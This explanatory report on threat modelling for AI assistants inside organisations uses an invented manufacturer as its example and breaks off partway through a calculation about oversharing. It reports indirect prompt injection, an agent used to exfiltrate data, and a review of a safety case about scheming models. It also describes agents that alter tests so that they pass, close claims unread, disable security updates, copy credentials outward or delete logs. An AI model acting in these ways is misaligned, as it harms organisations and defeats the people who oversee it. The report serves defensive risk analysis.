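# Threat models for AI assistants used inside organisations

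## What internal AI assistants are and what a threat model does

An internal AI assistant is an AI system that an organisation provides to its own staff. Some are chat tools that draft a letter or explain a spreadsheet formula. Others are agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a file system, a browser or a database. The focus here is on ordinary users, meaning authorised employees who do their normal work and do not intend to cause harm or defeat a safeguard. They can still cause harm, because an assistant gives them quick access to information and systems that they may not fully understand, and because the assistant itself makes mistakes. A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, what could harm it and how, and what the organisation does about it.

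### Four designs

Products that go by the name "assistant" differ most in what they can read and what they can change.

A general chat tool reads only what the employee types, pastes or uploads, and it changes nothing outside the conversation. Harm can come from the input, such as a customer list that the tool's supplier keeps, or from a wrong answer that the employee then uses.

An assistant with retrieval searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this design "internal business augmentation" in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* and give summaries and data analysis as typical uses. The model may run on the organisation's own machines or a supplier's, and the documents may come from company data, the web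 or both. The assistant can read far more documents than any one employee has opened, but it only produces text.

A coding agent reads source code and the output of the commands it runs, edits files, and starts programs. In many set-ups, it can also reach any server or database that the engineer using it has a password for.

The fourth design is an agent that acts in business systems, for example by sending email, booking meetings, updating customer records or approving payments. What it can do depends on the permissions people give it, which tend to be broader than necessary. In guidance written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In a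 longer example, well-meaning staff give a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". The organisation reviews those permissions only at launch, and an attacker eventually exploits them.

The guidance also draws the most important distinction among the four designs. Generative AI makes content for a person to use or act on, while an agent can take the action without waiting for anyone. With a chat tool or a retrieval assistant, a person has to act on the output before it has any effect, though that person may not check it carefully.

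### An example organisation

The example throughout this report is Tarnbrook, an invented manufacturer of industrial pumps with 2,000 staff. Tarnbrook offers its employees all four assistant designs, and three of those employees appear repeatedly.

The finance clerk joined three weeks ago. He processes supplier invoices, knows little about how the company stores its files, and asks the assistant things he would rather not keep asking his colleagues. The engineer has maintained the ordering system for eleven years. She runs a coding agent under her own login, which also gives access to the live order database. The manager heads the warranty team and cannot program. He described what he wanted in plain English, using a tool that Tarnbrook provides, and an afternoon later he had a small agent that reads warranty claims from a shared mailbox, looks up the order, answers the customer and issues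 a credit note of up to £200. The agent runs under his account.

| Design | What it can read at Tarnbrook | What it can change | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat tool | Text and files that an employee supplies | Nothing outside the conversation | The clerk, to reword emails to suppliers |
| Assistant with retrieval | Policies, contracts and project files that the employee's account can open | Nothing; it returns text and links | The clerk, to find out how things work |
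| Coding agent | Source code, logs, the live order database | Code, scripts, order records | The engineer |
| Agent in business systems | The warranty mailbox, order and claim records | Claim records, outgoing email, credit notes | The manager, and indirectly every customer who writes in |

The most experienced of the three has the most dangerous access, but she is also the most likely to notice when something looks wrong. The manager's agent can spend money, and he could not say exactly which permissions it has.

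### Four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces threat modelling to four plain questions. Shostack and others worked out the wording between 2006 and 2014, partly at Microsoft. The example of the manager's agent shows how the questions work.

The first question is "What are we working on?" A team usually answers it with a sketch, which here would show a mailbox, a language model, the claims system and the credit-note function, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Shostack advises against asking "What are we building?" because it leads people to analyse everything they have already finished, where changes are hardest to make. His advice suits a software team that meets every week better than it suits the manager, because nobody has worked on his agent since the afternoon he made it and there is no meeting at which someone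 would ask the question.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack prefers this to asking about "threats" because people without security training can answer it and it avoids arguments over terms. It also helps ordinary users because it doesn't presuppose an attacker. For example, the agent might credit a customer twice because she wrote twice about the same broken pump, or send one customer's address to another with the same surname. A question about who might attack the warranty mailbox could easily miss both errors.

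The question "What are we going to do about it?" can have a non-technical answer. Shostack lists the usual choices of risk management: an organisation can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Tarnbrook could reduce the risk by having the agent draft credit notes for a human to send, or remove it by taking away the agent's credit-note function. It could also accept the risk, if it decides that an occasional mistaken £200 credit costs less than the staff time needed to prevent it, and record that decision so that whoever takes over the agent knows it was deliberate.

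The last question, "Did we do a good job?", asks whether the work was effective and worth the effort. Shostack's colleagues on the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement of principles, changed "good" to "good enough", which is kinder to beginners. He sees the appeal but objects that "good enough" is hard to define over the long run. He suggests watching for signs such as less rework and fewer serious findings from tests and incident reports.

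His paper is based on professional experience, and his firm sells training in the method. He reports no comparison between teams that used the questions and teams that did not. Teams can use the questions to organise an inquiry. The questions can help Tarnbrook see that the double credit is possible, but not how often it will happen. That depends on how agents and people behave, so Tarnbrook needs other evidence to estimate it.

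### Assets, actors and boundaries

An asset is anything whose exposure, alteration or loss would hurt the organisation. Tarnbrook's assets include its file of supplier bank details and its ordering system. An actor is any person or program that can affect an asset. The clerk and the manager's agent are both actors. A customer who has never visited the building is also an actor, because the agent will read the customer's email.

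A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. One lies between the warranty mailbox and the manager's agent, because anyone can write to the mailbox, while the agent acts with the manager's rights. The Australian guidance warns of phishing emails whose text leads an email-reading agent to download malicious software. This is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in material it reads, as if they came from its user. Another boundary, between the personnel department's folders and the search index that the clerk's assistant uses to answer questions, is easier to overlook because it lies wholly inside the company.

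Security specialists classify harm to an asset by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information receive it. Tarnbrook loses confidentiality when the clerk asks how the company approves overtime and the answer includes a passage from a draft list of redundancies. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and change only in authorised ways. If the engineer asks her coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent does so by changing the rule that calculates trade discounts, every quotation that afternoon goes out wrong. Availability means that systems work when people need them. If the manager's agent answers a customer's automatic out-of-office message, and its reply triggers another, the two programs may exchange messages all weekend, and on Monday the claims team cannot get into its mailbox.

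One fault can damage all three. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, several agents share a job, and a small flaw makes them keep handing unclear subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false output, which others accept as true. In that state, one agent picks a bad third-party tool that gives access to sensitive documents. The scenario is an illustration, not a reported incident. The first two stages need no attacker, and in the third the tool may just be misconfigured.

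### Ordinary users and other insiders

The idea that a loyal employee can be a security problem is older than AI assistants. In 2013, the CERT Insider Threat Team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wrote a working definition of an unintentional insider threat. It covers a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's network, system or data and who, "through action or inaction without malicious intent", causes harm or substantially raises the probability of serious harm later. The harm is to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or information systems. The team soon added the word "unwittingly" and extended the harm from information systems to an organisation's resources in general, including money, according to its *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014).

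Official usage in the United States also doesn't require malice. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), refers to an insider who does harm "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) reasons that if an insider risk requires only authorised access and actions that can do damage, an AI model with access to sensitive systems qualifies as well as a person does. This consequence was not foreseen when the early definitions were written. On the paper's view, Tarnbrook has two insiders with access to the warranty team's mailbox, the manager and his agent.

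CERT's category includes more than ordinary users. Its standard example is a guard who does not check badges and so lets in someone who sets fire to the building. The guard means no harm but knows he is breaking a rule, so "unwittingly" must refer to the harm, not the rule. For AI assistants, it helps to separate ordinary users, people who knowingly break rules but mean no harm, and people who do mean harm.

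Take the file of supplier bank details again. The clerk is an ordinary user when he asks the assistant for a list of supplier contacts and forwards it without noticing that it includes account numbers. He would be a careless rule-breaker if he knew that a colleague must check any list that leaves the finance department, and skipped the check because it was late on a Friday. A malicious employee copies the numbers in order to redirect a payment. An outsider may do the same through the clerk's account, after the clerk has typed his password into a false login page. (CERT would count the deceived clerk as an unintentional insider too, so a single incident can involve both.)

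Tarnbrook's logs might look much alike in all these cases, because each time an account opened a file it had the right to open, but the remedies differ. A label reading "contains bank details" would probably stop the clerk who had not noticed, but it would also help a thief. A second login step keeps out many people with stolen passwords but does not prevent honest mistakes. Least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, limits the damage whoever is using the account.

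A user's intent can also matter less than it seems when an agent does the work. The Australian guidance describes an update agent with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A well-meaning employee who was short of disk space could have caused the same deletion with the same request.

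Counts of real cases seldom separate these groups. Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, in *Unintentional Insider Threat* (2014), analysed the 35 early CERT cases that had enough detail. Accidental disclosure accounted for 49 per cent, lost or stolen portable equipment for 28, malicious code that an outsider introduced by deception for 17 and paper records for 6. They called the results preliminary, and the CERT Insider Threat Team later noted that organisations are reluctant to report such incidents, so the percentages cover only known cases. A report by the research firm Ponemon, cited in TechTarget's coverage of the RSAC 2026 security conference, attributed 53 per cent of insider incidents to negligence or error, 20 per cent to compromised or manipulated users and 27 per cent to malice. Its "negligence or error" category counts the guard and the clerk together.

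### Three meanings of "internal AI risk"

"Internal AI risk" currently has three meanings. Here it means the risk from assistants that an organisation has approved and given to its staff.

It may also refer to shadow AI, the tools and accounts that staff use for work without the organisation's approval. BRG's *Your Biggest Insider Threat Is No Longer Human*, a consultancy's page, lists typical cases: employees upload internal documents to outside chat tools, let meeting assistants publish summaries of confidential discussions, or give AI browsers access to company systems. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise’s Most Dangerous Insider* attributes much of this to convenience rather than malice, and notes that the usual controls and monitoring are missing. Both are trade sources and describe a pattern without measuring it. The line between shadow AI and approved use is also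 less clear than the name suggests. If the manager had built the same agent on an outside service with his own credit card, it would be shadow AI, but the double credit would cost Tarnbrook just as much.

Researchers who study the companies that build the most advanced models use the phrase in yet another way. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), internal use covers a developer's own use of unreleased models, and of released models with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for about six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. The paper covers sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the model, whether by a rogue employee or by a model acting on its own initiative. It explicitly excludes unintended failures, such as wrong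 code from a model that was not up to the task. Those failures are a large part of the problem for a company like Tarnbrook, which limits how much it can borrow from a risk report written for a frontier laboratory.

This report therefore covers shadow AI and developers' own models only where they are relevant to approved assistants, such as when staff use an outside tool because the approved one will not do what they need.

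## How internal threat models differ from external ones

Tarnbrook also has a public chatbot on its website, which answers questions about pump sizes and spare parts from the published catalogue. A threat model for this chatbot would be quite different from one for the assistants Tarnbrook gives its staff.

| | Public chatbot | Internal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who the users are | Anyone, including people who want to break it | Employees and contractors, nearly all doing normal work |
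| How the company identifies them | Not at all, or by an email address | A company login tied to a job and a manager |
| What data and tools it reaches | The published catalogue | Company files, mailboxes, source code, live databases |
| Which safeguards people often relax | Few, because strangers test them daily | Confirmation steps, access limits, monitoring alerts |
| Who suffers the harm | Mainly the person asking, and the company's reputation | Often someone who asked nothing: a colleague, customer or supplier |
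| How the company notices failure | Complaints, screenshots, outside testers | An employee who spots it, or a log that someone reads |
| What remedy exists | Correct the answer, compensate the user, switch the chatbot off | Restore the data, withdraw access; a disclosure stays disclosed |

Some visitors to a company's website will try to make its chatbot insult a competitor or promise a free product. They may be rare, but a busy site will get some, so the chatbot's designers have to plan for them. Employees have little reason to do this, but they make requests that no stranger could, because they have confidential files to upload and live systems to change.

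Logins let Tarnbrook give the clerk and the engineer different permissions, and later ask either of them what they were trying to do. A login is less informative once an agent is involved. The manager's agent runs under his account, so the log shows the same name whether he or the agent issued a credit note. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to any agent missing from a central register.

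The damage a mistake does depends largely on what the system can access. If the website chatbot confuses two similar part numbers, one customer orders the wrong seal, but if the engineer's coding agent confuses them while editing the order database, every customer who orders that seal gets the wrong one. The table compares typical cases, and there are exceptions. Some public chatbots can look up accounts or start refunds, while Tarnbrook's general chat tool is internal but can't access anything outside the conversation.

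Which safeguards staff relax depends on the organisation. Delaney and colleagues point out that staff at the companies that build the most advanced models may use versions without the safety filters that the public gets. Tarnbrook buys its models, so it is unlikely to have such a version, and its staff are more likely to remove ordinary precautions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that employees of Google's AI laboratory might turn off confirmation prompts to save time, reuse live passwords in a test system, or loosen monitoring because it produces too many alerts. The reviewers identified these possibilities by analysis and did not count how often they happen.

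The harm often falls on someone who never used the assistant. If a clerk asks about overtime and the assistant shows him a draft list of redundancies, the clerk loses nothing, and the people on the list may never find out that he saw it.

Failures inside a company are also less visible. A customer who gets an absurd answer complains or posts a screenshot, whereas an employee may correct the answer and carry on, or not notice that it is wrong. Delaney and colleagues observe that a model used only within its developer's company does not get the outside testing, auditing and public attention that come with a product launch. Tarnbrook's models have been through a launch, but nobody outside the company has examined the manager's agent, so Tarnbrook depends on its logs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) recommends recording the prompts, the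 material given to the model with them, and which person or agent took each action.

Microsoft also recommends planning the response in advance, including steps that a system can take automatically, such as withdrawing access or disabling a feature. The Australian Signals Directorate adds the ability to reverse an agent's actions after a task and to restore an earlier version of the agent. Such measures can repair an order database but cannot make the clerk forget the list. The agencies also tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. This would settle who at Tarnbrook answers for the manager's agent, but would not by itself give a remedy to a colleague whose name was on the list.

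### Are internal assistants safer or more dangerous?

One view is that internal tools are safer because the organisation knows who uses them. Tarnbrook chose its employees, trains them and can discipline them, while a stranger who abuses the website chatbot can return under another name. Tarnbrook can also give an internal tool to ten users first, watch what they do, and then expand access.

Google DeepMind relied on a related idea in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The laboratory argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It reasoned partly that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill at hiding what it did. Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, reviewed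 the case over three months with little contact with the laboratory. They found no worked examples or data behind that step and judged it an intuitive analogy. They also pointed to companies in which a single faulty change got past ordinary controls and caused enormous losses, although nobody had tried to hide anything.

Discipline deters people who are tempted to do wrong, but it does little to prevent an ordinary user's first accidental mistake. The clerk who forwards a supplier list without noticing the account numbers doesn't realise he is doing anything wrong. Knowing who he is helps Tarnbrook find out what happened and stop him from doing it again.

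The opposite view is that internal tools are more dangerous because they have access to so much. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) explains why human insiders can do more damage than outsiders. Insiders have the organisation's trust and legitimate access to valuable things, they understand the organisation and its security, and they may have authority over others. Their explanation concerns people who betray trust, but trust, access and authority also make honest mistakes worse. Understanding, however, helps prevent mistakes. The engineer knows which tables in the order database are live, which may stop her from approving a bad command.

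An organisation can limit what its internal tools have access to. Tarnbrook, for example, could limit the coding agent to a copy of the database and the clerk's assistant to finance documents. But much of an assistant's usefulness comes from its access, and every restriction makes some task slower. The people who feel the delay can often lift the restriction.

These two views are compatible. Deliberate abuse is probably rarer when the users are known staff, and wide access makes each failure more harmful. Neither argument includes incident counts from comparable internal and public systems, so they don't show which kind of system causes more harm overall.

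Some security specialists would reject the comparison because threats no longer divide into internal and external ones. The warranty agent is internal, but it reads email from anyone who has the address, so a stranger can give it instructions through indirect prompt injection. An outsider with the clerk's password has the clerk's access. A third-party component can bring an outsider's code into an internal tool. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Even an employee may be working for an outsider. According to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*, Western technology companies have received many job applications from people secretly working for the North Korean government. In line with this view, Microsoft advises treating every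 boundary where outside data can influence a model's prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default, wherever the system sits.

This view is the most convincing of the three on attacks, but it explains less about accidents. When the clerk's assistant shows him the redundancy list, the information moves from the personnel department's folders to the finance office without any outside content or stolen account. The distinction between internal and external threats also still matters for safeguards, because Tarnbrook can train its own staff, change their permissions and question them, but can do none of this with visitors to its website. A threat model for an internal assistant should therefore mark each trust boundary separately, including those inside the company.

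### Malicious insiders

Specialists disagree on who counts as an insider. Martin and Mercer use the term only for someone who breaks the organisation's trust in a way that could do damage, which excludes the clerk. Britain's National Protective Security Authority long used a similar definition, covering people who exploit, or mean to exploit, their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In 2023 it changed the definition to anyone who has or once had authorised access to the organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. That includes all 2,000 people at Tarnbrook and everyone who used to work there. Martin and Mercer note that the authority now calls the small dangerous minority "insider threats". A figure for "insider incidents" can therefore cover very different things, depending on the definition used.

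A malicious insider can get fast help from an AI agent that the company has already approved. In 2026, DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, ran controlled simulations in which someone with legitimate access used a commercial agent to gather company data and prepare it for transfer out of the organisation. The testers needed only simple requests and exploited no software flaw, as CyberScoop reports, so the supplier had nothing to patch. CyberScoop describes the result as a problem of governance and visibility. Lagonsin (2026), in *Agentic AI can move data in under 30 minutes*, adds that the agent worked through a trusted user's session and that its activity resembled legitimate work.

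The tests show that such theft is possible and could be hard to spot. They cannot show how often employees attempt it, and DTEX has a commercial interest in the subject. The difficulty also affects honest employees, because if Tarnbrook does not keep the prompts, it may be unable to tell whether an agent malfunctioned or followed a harmful instruction. If the supplier file left the company through the clerk's account, a stored request to "send the auditors our supplier list" would support his explanation. But stored prompts contain whatever employees typed, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that keeping prompts and company data in one place attracts attackers.

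The two problems also call for different communication. Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI developers send regulators details of their insider defences in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could use a published description as a guide. Safeguards against accidents usually need to be explained to staff. The clerk can only follow the rule about lists that leave the finance department if somebody has told him what it is and why it exists.

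### Harm without an adversary in published frameworks

Most security frameworks grew up around attackers, so it is worth checking what they do with a case like the clerk's.

NIST is preparing "control overlays" for AI. A control is a specific safeguard, such as event logging, and an overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. The planned overlay closest to Tarnbrook's situation is for organisations that adapt and use generative AI as an assistant. Organisations can choose whether to use the overlays.

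NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), has no draft of the assistant overlay. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026, and it still lists the overlay as a "proposed use case". Its only draft is an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast an outcome such as a machine breaking down. The October update renamed the project after an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The assistant overlay now refers to "Generative SI".

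In its outline, NIST (2026) plans to build the whole series by starting from its own classification of attacks on AI systems, matching each attack to controls in the catalogue, and adapting those controls to the use in question. Each control's entry includes a reference to the relevant attack. The clerk's overtime question does not obviously fit this method, because nobody attacked anything. Some of the resulting controls would still help him, such as least privilege, which the outline applies to services and models as well as to users. If Tarnbrook followed it properly, the redundancy list would never reach his assistant. A control against attackers can therefore prevent an accident, but someone who checks for gaps using the attack list will not discover that the accident is possible.

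A company like Tarnbrook faces two further difficulties. NIST assumes the organisation already has a standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance, which many private companies do not. NIST also plans to finish the series only in 2027, if it has the resources.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance cover a wider range of agent risks. They sort these risks into five categories, and each can arise without an attacker.

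| Risk category | What the agencies mean | How it could arise at Tarnbrook by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its function needs | The manager's agent inherits his right to open his team's appraisals |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because it checks permissions only at start-up | An agent can still open a folder that Tarnbrook closed to it an hour ago |
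| Behaviour | An agent pursues a goal in an unintended way or misreads the request | Asked to clear the backlog of claims, the agent closes them unread |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass errors on to one another | One agent's wrong order number becomes another agent's wrong credit note |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which step or decision led to an action | Tarnbrook cannot tell a customer why it refused her claim |

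Under behaviour, the agencies call misinterpretation of human intent "a common risk" and blame ambiguous or poorly defined tasks. In their example of an unintended shortcut, nobody intends harm, but an agent assigned to keep a system running for as long as possible turns off security updates because they require a restart.

Their longer scenarios, one for each category, mostly involve attackers, though. A malicious person drives the privilege, design and behaviour scenarios. The structural scenario works with either a malicious tool or a misconfigured one. Only the accountability scenario, in which several agents together produce a wrong payment or record, has no attacker in any version. A reader who relies more on the scenarios than on the definitions could conclude that accidents are a side issue.

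The agencies generally advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The warranty agent may not meet that standard even with its £200 limit, because it reads customers' letters and pays out money. A coding agent with access to the live order database clearly fails it. To follow this advice, Tarnbrook would have to give up some of the uses it bought the agents for.

Research on AI developers treats accidents in two very different ways. Delaney and colleagues organise internal risk around two threat vectors, or sources of harm: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee or contractor who abuses access. For each, they ask about means, motive and opportunity. In their scheme harm requires all three, so a person or model without a harmful motive poses no risk of the kind they study. This is consistent with their decision to leave unintended failures out of scope. Tarnbrook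 could therefore complete their assessment, conclude that its clerk has no motive, and learn nothing about the redundancy list. The questions about means and opportunity are still useful to Tarnbrook, because they cover what an assistant is able to do and what its permissions allow.

Barrett and colleagues include accidents among the ways an internally used model could cause severe harm. In the class they call "Harm Triggered Unintentionally by GDM Employee Actions" (GDM is Google DeepMind), an employee creates unsafe conditions and the model does damage within them. The causes they give include excessive permissions, badly isolated test systems, instructions without firm limits, and "faulty mental models", where the employee misunderstands what the agent can reach or what the safeguards stop. A slow response can make the damage worse, and people may respond slowly because they are unsure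 whether an incident is real or who has the authority to shut the agent down.

In one example, a researcher tests an agent in an environment with powerful credentials and an open internet connection, and the agent copies credentials to an outside location. In another, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The change passes the automatic checks, a colleague approves it without seeing the danger, and the service fails when traffic rises. In a third, a security tool's repair contains a new weakness, which outsiders later exploit.

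The coding example is the only one that requires neither an attacker nor an agent that goes far beyond its task. It is also the closest to Tarnbrook, where the engineer's agent could change the order system in the same way. The reviewers rate all three examples as moderately plausible without further layers of protection, and say that an organisation should expect human error. These ratings are a small team's judgement and are not based on incident data. The team was also concerned with very large harms, such as losses above $1 billion. A misunderstanding can lead to a bad change in much the same way at a smaller company, but the likelihood and size of the harm may differ.

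Microsoft tells teams to account for "accidental misuse" by ordinary users as well as attacks, and describes three patterns. In the first, people overestimate the system and treat its output as expert judgement. In the second, they use an output for something it was not designed for, or assume that a safeguard exists when it does not. In the third, they accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. The manager fits the second pattern if he wrongly believes that the claims system will reject a duplicate credit note. Microsoft partly blames the system's design for the third pattern, which suggests changing the design rather than telling staff to be more careful. For example, showing the source next to the answer would make a wrong figure easier to notice.

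### What a small harm rate means for 2,000 people

Risk managers traditionally rank risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this does not work for very large systems, because a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service, and multiplying by a tiny likelihood makes a severe harm look negligible. Microsoft proposes prioritising risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the kind of response. People can deal with rare and severe failures by hand, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

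A calculation for Tarnbrook shows how far the objection applies to a medium-sized company. The figures are illustrative, and the harm rate in particular is an assumption and not a measurement. Suppose that each of the 2,000 employees makes 10 requests a day on 220 working days a year:

2,000 × 10 × 220 = 4,400,000 requests a year

If one request in 100,000 causes harm:

4,400,000 ÷ 100,000 = 44 harmful events a year

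That is one every working week, from a system that causes no harm 99.999 per cent of the time. At Microsoft's rate of one in a million, Tarnbrook would have four or five a year rather than thousands a day.

Part of Microsoft's objection disappears if the team multiplies by the number of events per year instead of the chance per request, which gives a sensible average. If all 44 events were mistaken credits of £200, they would cost £8,800 a year, and Tarnbrook could compare this with the cost of having a person approve every credit note. The rest of the objection still holds, because an average treats 44 small losses the same as one loss 44 times as large, although a company may absorb the small ones easily and struggle with the large one. Some harms, such as the exposure of the redundancy list, also have no natural price. Ranking by impact alone gives a small security team little help in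 deciding what to work on first, because almost any tool with wide access can produce a frightening scenario.

The figure of 44 is also an average, and how close a particular year comes to it depends on whether the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. Failures are independent when, for example, separate employees happen to phrase separate requests badly. The yearly total would then usually fall between about 31 and 57, and a year with no harm would be practically impossible.

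Now suppose the harm comes from a shared setting, such as the list of folders the search index may open. On 999 working days out of 1,000, the setting is right and causes no harm. On the other day, someone changes it by mistake, and one request in 100 causes harm until the evening. Staff make 20,000 requests that day, so there are 200 harmful events. The long-run rate is still 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000, or an average of 44 harmful events a year. But Tarnbrook would typically go four and a half years between bad days, and about four years in five would have no harm.

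If failures were independent, a trial year without harm would be strong evidence that the true rate was well below one in 100,000. But if they come from a shared setting, Tarnbrook should expect most years to be harmless even at that rate. Checking individual requests suits scattered errors. For a shared setting, it matters more who is allowed to change it, whether a small group tries the change first, and how quickly Tarnbrook can undo it.

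Ordinary software has already produced failures of this kind. Barrett and colleagues cite two examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one faulty change caused many failures before anyone could stop it.

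Safeguards can also fail for the same reason. If two checks each miss one error in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, but only if they fail independently. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out, which Tarnbrook could do with the warranty agent. But if both agents run on the same model, an ambiguous email that misleads one may well mislead the other, and the second check then adds much less than it would if their failures were independent. A person who compares the claim with the order record will also miss some errors, but probably not the same ones.

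## How an ordinary question can expose restricted information

The clerk wants to know how far his pay could rise, so he asks Tarnbrook's assistant, "What are the pay bands in finance, and which one am I in?" A policy document fully answers this question. Tarnbrook also has a spreadsheet listing each finance employee's salary, which a personnel officer shared with the whole company in 2021. Whether those salaries appear in the assistant's answer depends on five steps he doesn't see.

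### The path of the question

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) notes that an assistant with retrieval should fetch only documents that the person asking is allowed to open.

To apply that limit, the system first has to identify the clerk. Microsoft's white paper *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* explains the common method. After he signs in, the assistant receives an access token, a digital pass that represents both him and the application. It sends this token with every file request, so the file store can refuse anything he could not open himself. An easier method is to connect the assistant through one account that can open everything. The file store then receives the same login whoever is asking, and the only protection left is whatever filter the assistant's builders wrote.

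Next, the assistant searches an index, which is a copy of the documents' text prepared in advance. Many indexes match by meaning as well as by exact words, so a question about "pay bands" can find a sheet headed "FIN salaries". The index can also be out of date. Some connectors (the links between an AI tool and a file store) copy files into the AI supplier's systems at intervals. Microsoft calls the delay before a permission change reaches that copy a "stale permissions window". If the personnel department restricts access to the spreadsheet at nine in the morning and the connector updates at midnight, the assistant can still retrieve the salaries for another fifteen hours. A connector that queries the file store for each search avoids the delay, although the text it fetches still goes to the supplier.

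The system then drops whatever the clerk has no permission to open. It applies the permissions as they are set, which may not be what anyone intended. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, lists common mistakes such as sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's. At Tarnbrook, two managers could not open the spreadsheet on the day of a deadline, so the officer sent a link that worked for all staff, and that link still works.

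The remaining passages go into the model's input. Many organisations add another barrier here by attaching a sensitivity label, such as "confidential", to certain files and setting a rule that keeps files with that label away from the assistant. Security staff call this data loss prevention. Nobody labelled the 2021 spreadsheet, so the rule does not apply to it.

Finally, the assistant answers. It tells the clerk that finance has four bands, that he is in the second, and that his colleagues in that band earn between £27,400 and £31,900. A colleague had asked the same thing in the department's chat, so he pastes the answer there. The pasted text does not carry the spreadsheet's permissions with it. Sixty people can now read it, two of them contractors, and closing the spreadsheet will not remove it. (Pasting it into an outside AI tool would take it out of the company altogether.)

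### What the clerk can open and what he needs

Let A(u) be the set of files that user u can technically open, and N(u) the set that u needs for work. Oversharing is A(u) \ N(u), the files that u can open but does not need. Minasyan similarly defines it as employees having access to more information than their roles need.

Now let M(q) be the set of files that match a question q. An assistant with a flawless permission filter draws on the files that both match the question and are open to the user:

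M(q) ∩ A(u)

This set has two parts. M(q) ∩ A(u) ∩ N(u) contains the files that help the clerk do his job, such as the policy on pay bands. M(q) ∩ (A(u) \ N(u)) contains files that match his question and that he can open but doesn't need to see, such as the spreadsheet. The filter removes nothing from the second part, because every file in it has passed the permission check. Enforcing A(u) perfectly therefore still exposes overshared files. To prevent this for every possible question, Tarnbrook would have to shrink A(u) to fit inside N(u).

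That is difficult because, although a computer can list A(u), nobody keeps a list of N(u). The clerk's needs also change from week to week. For example, he may need a colleague's supplier files for a fortnight while she is ill. Access tends to grow because administrators will quickly get complaints if they remove too much of it, but may never hear about it if they remove too little.

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites a 2025 estimate by Concentric AI, a data-security company, that 16 per cent of business-critical data was overshared in the average organisation using the Microsoft 365 office software. Petri does not explain how Concentric decided which files people needed, and the figure depends heavily on that decision.

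An assistant also makes an overshared file much more likely to be found. Without one, the clerk would have to suspect that the spreadsheet existed, work out where it was and open it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches and summarises an organisation's documents, email and chats. According to Microsoft's guide *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, it gives users no new access but makes the access they already have "far more visible and efficient". Sensitive personnel files on a site open to all staff may go unnoticed for years, then appear as soon as someone asks a question that matches them.

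Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) that people designed permission systems on the assumption that enough friction would deter the overly curious, but that agents do not get tired or frustrated. The effect on ordinary users may be larger than his argument suggests, because the clerk was not curious about his colleagues' salaries and would not have looked for them even without that friction.

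Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose that all 2,000 employees can open the spreadsheet and that, in a year, one in 1,000 comes across it while browsing:

2,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 people

Now suppose that one employee in ten asks the assistant about pay once during the year, and that the search selects the spreadsheet for one such question in five:

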